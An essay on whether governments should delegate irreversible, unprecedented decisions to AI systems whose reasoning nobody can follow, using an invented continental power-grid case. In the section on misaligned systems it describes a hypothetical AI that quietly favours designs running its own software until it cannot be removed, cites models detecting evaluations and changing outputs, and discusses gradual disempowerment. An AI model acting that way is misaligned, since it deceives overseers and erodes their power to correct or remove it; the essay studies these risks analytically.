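# Delegating high-consequence decisions to AI systems whose reasoning humans cannot follow

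## What it means to hand over a decision one cannot follow

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving the system the power to settle it, either by law or because the people in charge always accept its advice. Delegation poses a particular problem when the system is opaque, meaning that the people relying on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Philosophers of science have encountered this problem in computer simulations, engineers in cockpits, and courts in credit scoring. It is hardest when a mistake would do great harm and nobody has made the same kind of decision before.

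### A grid that nobody has built before

An invented case, with invented figures, illustrates the problem. The government of a continental federation must approve or refuse a plan to rebuild the power grid that serves its 300 million inhabitants. The work would take fifteen years and cost 600 billion euros. The plan would replace central control rooms with millions of small controllers in substations, batteries and solar plants, which would balance supply and demand by adjusting to one another. No country has ever run a grid this way. If the government refuses, it could rebuild the grid along conventional lines.

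An AI system has analysed the proposal and recommends approval. It has a good track record on ordinary grid projects. Over eight years, it forecast the costs, loads and outages of 400 of them and was more accurate than the government's engineers on 340. The engineers can confirm most of the points in its written rationale, but those points would support the conventional design about equally well, and no engineer can say why the system recommends the new one. If the recommendation is right, the continent gets cheaper power and fewer outages for decades. If it is wrong, a fault in how the controllers respond to one another could black out the continent for weeks. Nobody has measured the probability of such a blackout, so the expected loss is unknown.

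The decision is high-consequence, irreversible and unprecedented, and these are separate properties. A decision is high-consequence when getting it wrong would do more harm than the people affected could easily absorb. It is irreversible when nobody can undo it without unacceptable losses once the mistake is discovered. It is unprecedented when there are too few comparable past cases to predict its outcome.

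Many decisions have only one or two of these properties. Trading algorithms have lost billions of dollars in a few minutes, but Shneiderman (2020) points out in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. Amputating a leg is serious and irreversible, but surgeons have done it often enough to know the odds. A village can try a playground layout nobody has used before and restore the old one within a week.

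The grid has all three properties, though the handover becomes irreversible only gradually. The government could still cancel and pay off the contractors in the first year, but the old control rooms are gone by the tenth. It matters which property a given argument depends on. A smaller pilot region would lower the stakes, keep the decision reversible and provide a little precedent, but nobody knows how well the behaviour of a small grid of this kind predicts that of a large one.

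### Why nobody can follow the recommendation

Much of the vocabulary here comes from Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the output deserves belief. Opacity in this sense is always relative to a person, so software that baffles a minister may be clear to an engineer.

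Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three reasons people cannot follow an algorithm's decisions: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. Secrecy is the simplest. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose after a lender refused a woman a loan based on negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It knew which elements went into the calculation and how much each one weighed, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose them. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this shallow opacity and treats it as a matter of power. An order to disclose would end it. Technical illiteracy can be remedied by hiring or training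 people with the necessary expertise.

Neither remedy would let the grid engineers follow the system's reasoning. Even if the developer handed over everything and the government recruited the best control engineers alive, they would be looking at a trained neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by millions or billions of connections. A training procedure has adjusted the strengths of those connections a little at a time until the outputs scored well. Nobody wrote the rules that the network ended up with, so even its makers, who know the general architecture and the training method, don't know what the resulting numbers jointly represent. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys's later work calls this "representational opacity", a term that covers both the content of the network's model and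 the way the network built it.

Humphreys used a stronger term for such cases, *essential* epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone when their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. He applied the term to simulations because their computations are too fast and too complex for any human, or group of humans, to reproduce or understand.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) examine what it means to say that it is "impossible" for a person to know the relevant elements, which they read as the steps of a justification. A person may lack access to the steps, or may have full access but be unable to survey them, which means checking them all in finite time. Someone who knows the hardware and writes a machine-code program that prints two words can justify every step, but doing the same for a large program would take too long. Surveying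 a billion steps is logically possible for a human, but Durán and Formanek settle on a common-sense reading of "impossible", in which the steps exceed the limited time, space and mental capacity of human beings.

In Müller's terms, the grid system has standard or "black box" opacity, a category that includes learned networks their own makers cannot explain. The category also includes what experts could find out after research, so it overlaps a good deal with Humphreys's essential opacity, and the grid system falls under both. Müller's "deep opacity" does not apply to the grid system, despite its name, because he reserves it for questions that no expert could ever answer, such as what a set of personal data might reveal once someone combines it with other data or invents a new method of analysis.

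This opacity need not be permanent or total. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) expects techniques for explaining AI systems to reduce what is impossible to know, though some systems may stay opaque to even the best techniques. The relevant limit for the government is what its engineers can follow in practice, with the tools they have, before the decision is due.

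The minister can have other engineers question her own engineers and ask what would have changed their minds, but she can find nobody who follows the AI system's reasoning. That difference is real even if it narrows with time. A sceptic will say that ministers have never followed the reasoning behind large projects and have always relied on experts. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, largely agrees. He holds that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a large language model's output in real time, and perhaps not afterwards in every case that matters, but he sees the same kind of opacity in bureaucracies and human experts. D. S. Battistoli, commenting under the essay, answered that a ruler can at least send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy acted as it did, while nobody could audit a language model in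 that way. Schliesser liked the point but would not rule out models that people can audit better.

### Four things people mean by understanding a system

An engineer who says she understands the grid system could mean that she can predict its behavior, can check its output, follows its reasons, or knows how it works internally. Each can be true without the others, and many disputes about opaque AI come from confusing them.

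Prediction means knowing beforehand what the system will do. After watching 400 forecasts, an engineer may guess correctly that it will favour any design with plenty of batteries, without having any idea why. Someone can also understand how a system works and still be unable to predict it. A physics student can write down the full equations of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, but be unable to say where it will be a minute after a hard push.

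Checking an output means establishing that it is sound, which people can often do without being able to produce it themselves. If a computer reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how the computer found the factors. Engineers can check parts of the grid recommendation this way, by adding up the costs and testing whether each line can carry its load. But they have no comparably short test of whether millions of controllers will stay stable together through forty years of storms.

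To follow the reasoning, a person must also be able to say which considerations led to the conclusion, why they support it, and what would have changed it. An engineer who followed the reasoning behind the recommendation might say that the new design is better because it isolates a fault faster, but that it would be worse if messages between controllers took longer than a fifth of a second. People usually want this kind of explanation when they ask "why?" about a decision that affects them. Müller gives the example of a rejected credit card applicant, who wants reasons that justify the decision and would get little from a causal account of what the computer did.

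Knowing the mechanism means knowing which parts the system has and how they cause the output. Zednik notes that the relevant elements of a system can be physical structures, mathematical facts or reasons, which explains how someone can know a lot about one sort and nothing about another. People follow one another's reasons every day, for example, while knowing nothing about neurons. A complete printout of the network's connection strengths describes the mechanism but contains no reason for preferring one grid to another. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) describes a similar problem with simulations, where a person who stopped one midway and looked inside could neither reconstruct how it got there nor work out what it would do next.

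Research on a network's mechanism may one day reveal the reasons for its decisions. But a vendor who offers the government a map of the network's circuits, or tests showing that its behaviour is predictable, has not yet explained why the new grid is better.

### From advice to delegation

Authorities seldom hand over a decision in one go. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea work, and people still use its descendants. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, places its own levels in that line. At the bottom of the original scale the computer offers no help. Higher up, in the summary that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* gives, it suggests one alternative, then carries out its suggestion if the human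 approves, then allows the human a restricted time to veto, then acts and informs the human afterwards. At the top it decides everything and ignores the human. For an authority that grants approvals, four steps are enough:

1. Information: the system simulates the new grid and reports the results, and people weigh them.
2. Recommendation: the system advises approval, and people decide whether to take the advice.
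3. Default approval with a veto: the system's approval takes effect after ninety days, say, unless the minister stops it.
4. Final decision: the system's approval is the approval.

Aviation shows why people give a system more control. An older ground-proximity warning tells the pilot to pull up, but the pilot has to act. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) contrasts it with automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control if the pilot does not respond and informs the pilot afterwards. The argument for automatic control is that pilots often perform badly when the alarm sounds, and failure means a crash. Shneiderman likewise accepts full computer control for airbags and pacemakers, where a human has no time to step in. That argument does not apply to the grid, because the government has months to decide. Any case for letting the system decide has to rest on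 its deciding better.

Moving from a recommendation to default approval is a large change when the system is opaque, even though it looks like a small change in procedure. A minister who receives a recommendation needs a reason to approve it, but once the system's decisions take effect unless she vetoes them, she needs a reason to object. She will struggle to find one if she cannot follow the system's reasoning.

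The step on paper can also differ from the step in practice. The credit agency SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and that its contractual partners made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a lender draws strongly on the score, producing it already counts as an automated decision under EU data protection law. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could escape the duties attached to such decisions by calling its work preparatory, and the lender generally lacks the information to explain the score. The ruling protects individuals and does not govern the approval of power grids, but its reasoning is useful there too. A cabinet that has never refused the system's advice and has no means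 of assessing it has delegated the decision, even if the statute gives that decision to the cabinet. Such acceptance is deference, meaning that it rests on trust in the system rather than on an assessment of its reasons.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice separate from its capability. For example, a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer). They consider the lowest level, in which the user stays in charge throughout, well suited to high-stakes work that demands expertise.

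Shneiderman goes further and rejects the single scale, because it suggests that more automation must mean less human control. He wants designs with a great deal of both. Later work by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which he cites, splits the task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing and acting, so a government could automate the analysis and keep the choice. For the grid, a minister who kept the choice would still have little control, because nobody can follow the analysis and the minister would have to take it on trust.

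There are three views on what the government should do with the recommendation. The first is that the decision should stay with people who can follow the reasons for it, even if they will sometimes decide worse than the machine. The second is that whoever decides best, human or machine, should make the decision, whether or not anyone can follow how. The third is that people should decide, using arguments they can check without following them in full.

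## The case for keeping the decision with people who can follow the reasons

Two arguments support leaving the grid decision with people who can follow the reasons for it. The answerability argument is that a government owes the people it governs reasons for its decisions and a response when they object. If it is sound, the government should not delegate the decision even to a system that never makes a mistake. The safety argument is that an approval may rest on a mistake, which no one can catch if no one can follow the reasoning. This would apply even if the government owed nobody an explanation. People often treat the two as one argument, but they have different premises, so an objection that weakens one may not weaken the other.

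### What a decider owes to one person

The duties are easiest to see when a decision concerns a single person. *Position: AI's growing due process problem* (Rane, 2025) describes *KW v. Armstrong*, a class action by adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The state had cut the aid budgets that allowed them to live in their communities. A statistical tool calculated the budgets, a program generated the notices, and the state refused to disclose the details because it considered them trade secrets. The court rejected that defence, and the plaintiffs won because the notices made it very hard to find out why their budgets had shrunk or to challenge the cuts.

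The tool was bad as well as secret. Its model rested on 733 data points, and the state itself estimated that it would give 15 per cent of people too little. The case shows how reasons help people expose a poor decision, but it does not settle whether a government also owes people reasons when its decision is good.

Under American due process law, officials must give notice of their reasons, hold a hearing and provide a neutral decision-maker before they take away certain rights and benefits. Behind these rules are a duty of consideration, which is to give a person's circumstances and interests their proper weight, and a duty of explanation, which is to tell the person why the decision went as it did. An official can meet one duty and breach the other, for example by sending a well-written explanation without having read the person's file.

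An opaque system makes it hard to know whether anyone has met the duty of consideration. Suppose a coastal town objects that its only hospital sits at the end of a weak power line. The engineers add the objection to the system's input, and the recommendation stays the same. Perhaps the system gave the hospital due weight and other benefits outweighed it, or perhaps the objection made no difference. The engineers could run the system with and without the objection to see whether any of its numbers changed, but they still would not know whether the hospital had counted as a reason.

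Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, collects several arguments for why people should be able to follow the reasons for a decision even when it is right. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom he quotes, hold that a just procedure lets defendants be heard even when a court would reach the right verdict without hearing them. Vredenburgh grounds a right to explanation in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules in advance to plan their lives, and the reasons afterwards to get mistakes corrected.

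### From one applicant to 300 million people

Approving the grid will affect 300 million people, most of them a little, but there is no applicant whose file an official could have misread. Self-advocacy is a poor fit too, because residents cannot change their conduct to qualify for a better grid. A few people do have personal claims, such as a farmer who loses a field to a substation or a technician whose control room closes, and they deserve the same hearing as anyone else. But the government could settle all of those claims with compensation and still not know whether to build the grid.

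The political philosopher Seth Lazar's argument applies better here because it starts from the public. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Even when officials use power well, it is in tension with individual freedom, equality between citizens and a community's control over its own affairs. He therefore asks what officials use their power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it, and a good outcome settles only the first question.

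Applied to the grid, the answerability argument runs as follows:

1. Approving the grid is an exercise of governing power over everyone who will depend on it.
2. Governing power is legitimate only if the people who authorise it can find out whether the government is using it properly and has the right to use it.
3. They can find this out only if the government can explain how and why it decided.
4. If an opaque system settles the matter, nobody can explain why.
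5. So the government may not let an opaque system settle it, however good the system's decisions are.

Lazar calls the condition on legitimacy a publicity requirement and defends it with an invented case. A town appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, but she cannot establish whether he has any authority. Lazar argues that his order therefore gives her no reason to obey, and that the town failed to give him authority because it tried to do so in secret.

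The premise most open to dispute is that nobody can explain the system's decisions. Lazar himself thinks officials can meet much of the duty to explain without a detailed account of how a model works. They can say which rules the system applied, publish the data behind it, test whether a small change in the input would reverse the output, and show who authorised whom, back to the voters. That sort of explanation was enough in Australia's Robodebt scandal, where an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people on benefits. Once lawyers had established that the system averaged people's incomes, they could show that it was applying a rule it should not have applied.

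The government could do all of this for the grid, but Lazar also wants evidence that a system reaches its decisions for the right reasons, and the government has little of that. A lender can provide some by showing, over thousands of loans, that its system treats similar applicants alike. Lazar allows explanations that cover a whole decision system in this way, and says that the right level of explanation depends on the stakes and on what is feasible. But the grid is a single decision with very high stakes, and an account of how the system usually behaves would not explain why the public should live with this grid rather than the conventional one, which is what people most want to know.

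Lazar's conclusion is also milder than the one in the list. He imagines a person who follows an astrologer's advice in everything and, by luck, does well. She has less control over her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, he argues, a community is less self-governing to the extent that it relies on models nobody understands. That is a loss, but a community could decide to accept it.

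The best objection to the answerability argument is that refusing to delegate might lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the conventional grid would lead to 2,000 more deaths from outages over forty years than the better design. A government that refused the better design because it could not explain it would be accepting those deaths for the sake of a procedure. Patients take medicines whose workings nobody understands, provided that trials show they help. Lazar replies that patients can rely on trials, on doctors they have reason to trust, and on interests they share with those doctors. All of these are often missing when governments use AI, and nobody can run a randomised trial of a continental grid. He adds that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. But he accepts that a good enough end can justify objectionable means, though it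 leaves a moral residue. His argument therefore gives a government a weighty reason not to delegate, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

Voters might also choose delegation knowing that nobody could follow the system's reasoning. If 70 per cent of the federation voted for it, it would be odd to say that the government had imposed the decision on them. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which has to be informed and which people can withdraw. These voters would be fairly well informed, since they would know the limits of their understanding. But they could not withdraw their consent in year ten, when the old control rooms would be gone, and many of the people living with the grid by then would have been too young to vote on it.

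### Rule by algorithm and rule by experts

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) defines an algocracy as a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate decision-making must leave room for people to participate and to understand what is going on, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by narrowing that room.

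Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. People used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, which wastes less and moves stock faster. The workers know what the arrangement is for, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher expects public decisions to become similarly hard to follow, through a series of steps that each look sensible. He argues that when the state can coerce people, they need to know more than the general purpose of a decision. They must also be able to examine and criticise the factors behind it, though not every detail.

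*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of duties towards the public, and that algorithmic deciders do not seem to have such duties. That may be true of software, but a minister who adopts it still has those duties. The CJEU made a similar point about credit scores when it refused to let the split of work between the credit agency and the bank leave a gap in people's protection.

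Danaher only partly supports keeping the decision with people. He thinks there is a moral case for algocratic systems, which might find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss or treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. He also doubts that human review would help. Reviewers can't assess a system that nobody can interpret, and if experts can interpret it, citizens and courts will have to take their word for it, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

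The grid is an awkward case for this argument because perhaps a few hundred control engineers can follow the reasons for a conventional design, and most of the 300 million residents cannot. The best reply is that the engineers can follow one another's reasoning. A newspaper or an opposition party can find an engineer who disagrees, and she can explain where the official reasoning goes wrong in terms that other engineers have to answer. The public can then hold the government to account indirectly. This is much less than the comprehension Danaher asks for, but an opaque system offers no equivalent, because a dissenting engineer cannot follow its reasoning either.

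### Letting the system help without letting it decide

People can keep the decision and still use AI. Buijsman would avoid systems that largely replace human decisions and leave people to check outputs, but he would allow opaque systems to support people in other ways. He thinks those who care only about results should agree. An accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because its users may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Without reasons, they will also find it harder to correct mistakes later.

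He gives three examples from practice. One AI system for sepsis proposes hypotheses and suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty, and clinicians then make the diagnosis from test results they know how to read. In a Swedish breast cancer programme, a radiologist and an AI system examine each scan independently, and the patient goes for further tests if either flags a problem. A health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically, while employees review all the others without AI assistance so that a person can always explain a rejection.

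The sepsis arrangement would suit the grid well. The system could propose combinations of events that might bring the network down, such as a storm, a software update and a failed satellite link on the same night, and the engineers could simulate each one. If they then approved the grid, they could give their reasons without mentioning the AI. The insurance arrangement would have to be reversed, because the insurer can automate payments only since nobody contests them, whereas approving the grid is the dangerous outcome. A government could perhaps safely let a system send proposals back for more work, but not let it approve them.

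Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, only procedural arguments against using it remain. His examples also differ from the grid case, because clinicians have tests that can confirm sepsis, while the engineers have none that can confirm the new grid's stability. Even with the system's help, the engineers might still have to rely on their own judgement, which could be worse than the system's.

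*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines what overseers can still do when they can no longer follow what they oversee. Rost rated six existing arrangements, from sentencing tools in American courts to the voluntary commitments of the leading AI companies, on six standards taken from political theory. The most consistently strained standards were legitimacy and non-domination, by which he means that affected people can effectively contest decisions. The power to correct or halt a system and the ability of institutions to withstand failures depended more on how well the institutions were designed. The American medical device regulator, for example, can recall a device without following its algorithm.

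Rost acknowledges that his evidence is thin and offers his findings as hypotheses. He designed the framework and was the only rater, and the most capable AI systems in his sample also had the weakest institutions around them. Without the nuclear safeguards regime, which he included only as an analogy, the number of strained or failing standards rises from three for sentencing to six for the companies' commitments. If those commitments are also left out, the remaining counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show little sign of a trend.

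The distinction is still useful. A government that cannot follow a system's reasoning can keep the power to stop it, and for many purposes that may be enough. That power is weaker for the grid, because somebody has to know when to use it and stopping the system has to remain possible. The safety argument is about what happens when those conditions fail.

### One fatal approval

The safety argument starts from the claim that an opaque system that has done well on ordinary decisions can still make a fatal mistake on an unprecedented one. People who cannot follow its reasoning will miss some mistakes they would otherwise have caught, and they cannot repair the damage when a decision is irreversible. Delegation therefore removes a safeguard that nothing else replaces, so the government should keep the decision unless the system is so much more accurate than people that it makes up for the loss.

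The simplest way for this to end in catastrophe involves no ill will. The system finds in its data on ordinary grids that local faults stay local. They stay local because human operators step in, but nothing in the data identifies the operators as the reason. The new grid has no operators, and its controllers all run similar software. The engineers check the costs and line capacities and find them correct. The government approves the plan, and after ten years the old control rooms are gone. Then a cold night causes a voltage dip unlike any the controllers have handled. Millions of them disconnect within the same second, and each attempt to restart sets off another wave of disconnections. Pumps stop, hospitals run out of generator fuel, and the blackout lasts for weeks.

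An engineer who could follow the reasoning would have had a chance to prevent this. She would have seen that the recommendation depended on faults staying local, and she could have asked what keeps them local.

The value of reasoning that reviewers can follow depends on how often they catch mistakes in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human planners propose a fatally flawed design 4 per cent of the time and reviewers catch three in four of those flaws. About 1 per cent of the approved designs are then fatally flawed. Suppose also that an AI system proposes such a design only 2 per cent of the time, but reviewers cannot follow its reasoning and catch none of its mistakes. Then 2 per cent of its approved designs are fatally flawed, so the system is more dangerous even though it makes fewer mistakes. But if reviewers catch only one in four of the human planners' flaws, the human figure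 rises to about 3 per cent and the system is safer. The argument therefore holds only if reviewers who can follow the reasoning are also good at finding its flaws.

### A misaligned system with many approvals to give

A misaligned system pursues something other than what the people relying on it intend. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that such a system might arise by accident, because training, like a competitive economy or an ecosystem, can produce "greedy" patterns that tend to expand their own influence. These patterns can come to dominate a system's behaviour and cause sudden breakdowns.

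Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence will score well for as long as good scores bring it more decisions, so until then its results will look the same as those of a system that does what its makers want. Such a system might review 200 projects and each time slightly favour designs that need its own software to run. The favoured design would cost at most 1 per cent more, and the engineers who checked each choice would find it defensible. After ten years the software would run the ports, the water supply and the grid, and nobody could remove it without shutting them down. The system would then no longer depend on good scores, and its behaviour might change abruptly.

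Checking the approvals one at a time would not reveal the system's preference for its own software, because no single approval is wrong. Someone who could follow the reasoning would see that preference in it. An auditor who knew what to look for might also find it by comparing all 200 decisions, without following the reasoning behind any of them.

Nobody knows how likely any of this is. It requires a system whose aims persist from one approval to the next, and a model that only forecasts costs and loads and starts afresh with each project may have no such aims. Testing may not settle the question. Rost cites research in which leading AI models recognised evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their outputs, so a clean result may show only how a system behaves when it detects a test.

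### Institutions that stop needing people

The slowest route is what writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over institutions bit by bit because the institutions no longer need them. It involves neither a fatal mistake nor a system that is misaligned at the start.

Suppose an AI system runs the grid well, so the transport ministry adopts one, then the water authority, and those work well too. The ministries might then stop hiring planners, and the remaining ones would retire, taking their knowledge of the work with them. A government that needs thousands of engineers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content, and they can object, stall or resign when it does something outrageous. Once it can run without them, it has less reason to listen to them. Elections would continue, but the winners would inherit ministries in which nobody could carry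 out a policy the systems did not propose.

In his essay, Christiano predicts that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and he thinks this could lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe. A system that optimises easily measured things, such as costs and minutes of outage, may erode things that are harder to measure, such as a town's say in its own affairs, even as every indicator improves.

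In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described why people might be unable to turn back after delegating their work to 100 billion artificial employees. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees together would be powerful enough to stop them. He said that almost none of the "people" doing anything in the world would want the change undone. Danaher likewise warns that the threat can grow unnoticed in a society that adopted each system for good reasons.

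This argument gives the government a reason to limit how many decisions of this kind it hands over and to keep enough staff who could take them back. It gives little reason to refuse to delegate the grid in particular, because one delegated decision does not on its own make a federation's people powerless.

### Power that nobody can take back

All three routes are worst where the handover is irrevocable, and the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to shape the values of its Claude models illustrates why. The version updated in January 2026 requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). Anthropic mostly prefers to explain its reasons to Claude and rely on Claude's judgement, but it also sets what it calls hard constraints, which rule out some especially high-stakes behaviour altogether.

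These rules bind the model, but they do not stop a minister from giving it more power than she should, and they help only if the training has worked. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have got the values wrong. In a passage quoted in *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, the company expects that parts of its current thinking "will later look misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong", and it plans to revise the text as its understanding improves. A government that gave such a system power it could not take back would be stuck with any errors in the current version. That is a good reason to keep delegation revocable, but a weaker reason to insist that people understand every decision, since a company or government can correct a system without understanding everything it does.

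### A refusal can also be fatal

The strongest objection to the safety argument is that the alternative may be dangerous too. The conventional grid could have a flaw that engineers may overlook even though they follow every step of the reasoning behind it. Its expected deaths are a reason to reject it if opacity is a reason to reject the new design. The government takes a risk even if it keeps the decision, so it has to compare the two risks without knowing the size of either.

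Choosing a conventional power grid over an opaque system's design can fairly be defended on safety grounds. Engineers have run conventional grids for more than a century, know how they usually fail, and can usually restore power within hours or days, so the older design is likely to disappoint people without destroying anything irreplaceable. This defense depends on having a tolerable alternative. If a dam above a large city were cracking and every conventional repair would probably fail, refusing an opaque system's recommended repair because no engineer could follow it would not be the cautious choice. The safety argument would be much weaker in that case.

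### Human institutions are opaque too

Schliesser's comparison between language models and bureaucracies has some merit. Officials make up reasons after the event, committees reach compromises that no member would defend, and people sometimes make the real decision informally, over dinner. Critics therefore accuse those who demand explanations from AI of applying a double standard.

Lazar answers that an institution can give the explanations he has in mind without access to anyone's private motives, by showing which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it presented and who was entitled to decide. In *Rational Opacity*, a 2026 article for the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala accepts that government was opaque long before AI. He thinks AI's opacity is worse, because people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, if they persist, get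 it overturned.

The objection seriously weakens the answerability argument. If a government can legitimately approve a nuclear power station on the advice of engineers whose reasoning almost no voter follows, then legitimacy cannot require voters to follow the reasoning. A defender of the argument can require only that someone outside the government can question the people who did the reasoning, and that other experts can test their answers. An opaque system still fails this weaker standard, because nobody can establish whether the reasons it gives are the ones it acted on. Cabinets that decide in secret also fail it, so the defender should be equally willing to condemn them.

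The objection does less damage to the safety argument, which never assumed that human institutions were transparent. That argument does assume that people catch fatal mistakes often enough, and a closed committee may catch very few, so the objection weakens the case about a single fatal approval. It hardly affects the other two routes. A corrupt minister who wanted to steer 200 approvals for her own ends would need many officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. A single AI system handling all 200 could steer them without that cooperation, and a flaw in it can recur in every one. Lazar gives a small-scale example in COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that informs decisions about detaining defendants before trial in the United States. The head of the firm that makes it could influence such decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt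 a different understanding of fairness. Lazar notes that previously nobody could have done that except through the legislature and the courts.

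## What people lose when the reasons are beyond them

Suppose the government approves the new grid and the AI system turns out to have been right. Power gets cheaper, outages become rarer, and no hidden flaw ever blacks out the continent. The engineers still don't know why the grid they run works, and the problems this causes tend to grow with time.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why it is so. An apprentice at a substation may read in a manual that a transformer must not run above a certain temperature, and on an ordinary day that is enough to keep the transformer safe. Her older colleague knows that heat slowly destroys the paper insulation around the windings, so he can also handle cases the manual doesn't cover. He can work out that a short overload on a freezing night does little harm, and that a transformer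 with different insulation may need a different limit.

Someone reliable can pass on the apprentice's kind of knowledge just by telling her. Understanding is harder to pass on because the learner has to see how the facts depend on one another, which usually takes practice. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is something distinct from knowledge or just knowledge of more facts, such as causes. The grid engineers lack it on either view, because at best they know that the new design is better.

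### The grid ten years later

By the tenth year, the old control rooms are gone and millions of homes have replaced gas boilers with heat pumps. On cold evenings, the voltage in the northern provinces swings. The engineers could slow the controllers, add batteries or disconnect the north. Any of these might stop the swings, or might remove whatever keeps the rest of the grid stable. If the engineers knew that the design works only while messages between controllers arrive within a fifth of a second, they would measure the delays first, and might find that a security update had lengthened them. Because they don't know this, they have to test remedies on the live grid.

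Then an island state asks the engineers whether it should build the same kind of grid. They can report that theirs works, but not whether it works because of the controllers or because a continent is large enough to average out the weather. The islanders learn only that this kind of grid has worked once, in a very different place.

In the same year, a cyberattack abroad prompts the cabinet to ask how long the grid would take to restart after a complete shutdown. The ministry had only asked the AI system for the design with the fewest expected hours of outage, and the system answered correctly. An engineer who followed its reasoning would have noticed before approval that it did not cover restart time.

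Meanwhile, the people who worked in the control rooms are retiring. They can teach recruits how to replace a faulty controller, but they never knew why the controllers stay in step, so they can't teach that.

The AI system could also diagnose the swings, advise the islanders and train the recruits, and people might lose little in practice while it remained available and reliable. But they would have to defer to it again for each answer, in conditions less and less like those in which it earned its record. An error in its original model of the grid would probably also affect its repairs. A good system might even point out that the ministry had asked the wrong question, but someone at the ministry would have to understand enough to see that it was right.

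### A proof that mathematicians took apart

Something similar has happened in mathematics, where people can at least be sure that an answer is correct. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1.

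On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many n, the model's arrangements contain at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

The construction extends Erdős's. His grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with richer number systems, in which many more differences between points have length one. It used a sequence of increasingly complex systems and kept the bound on the size of the points fixed. The more natural approach, taking more and more points from a single system, only reproduces Erdős's result.

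Nine mathematicians verified and reworked the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version a few pages long that a first-year graduate student in number theory could largely follow. The model had used many prime numbers at once and had to control how each behaved in the larger number systems. After reading the proof, Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime was enough. The mathematicians still do not know why the model preferred a slightly more awkward family of number systems, but readers can follow the argument without knowing that.

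Mathematicians could build on the model's proof because they could follow it. The proof gave no value for δ. Sawin showed that 0.014 works, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, from June, took the work on explicit values further. Sawin also asked whether the method could settle two related problems, one about unit distances in three dimensions and one about how few different distances n points can have. He found serious obstacles in both and could explain them. Each prime contributes too little to offset the loss from using larger number systems. The grid engineers could not give the island state that kind of answer.

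Thomas Bloom, another co-author, asks whether any given AI proof has taught people something new about the problem. For this proof, his answer is "a moderated yes". Mathematicians learned that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected, but they gained no powerful new geometric tool.

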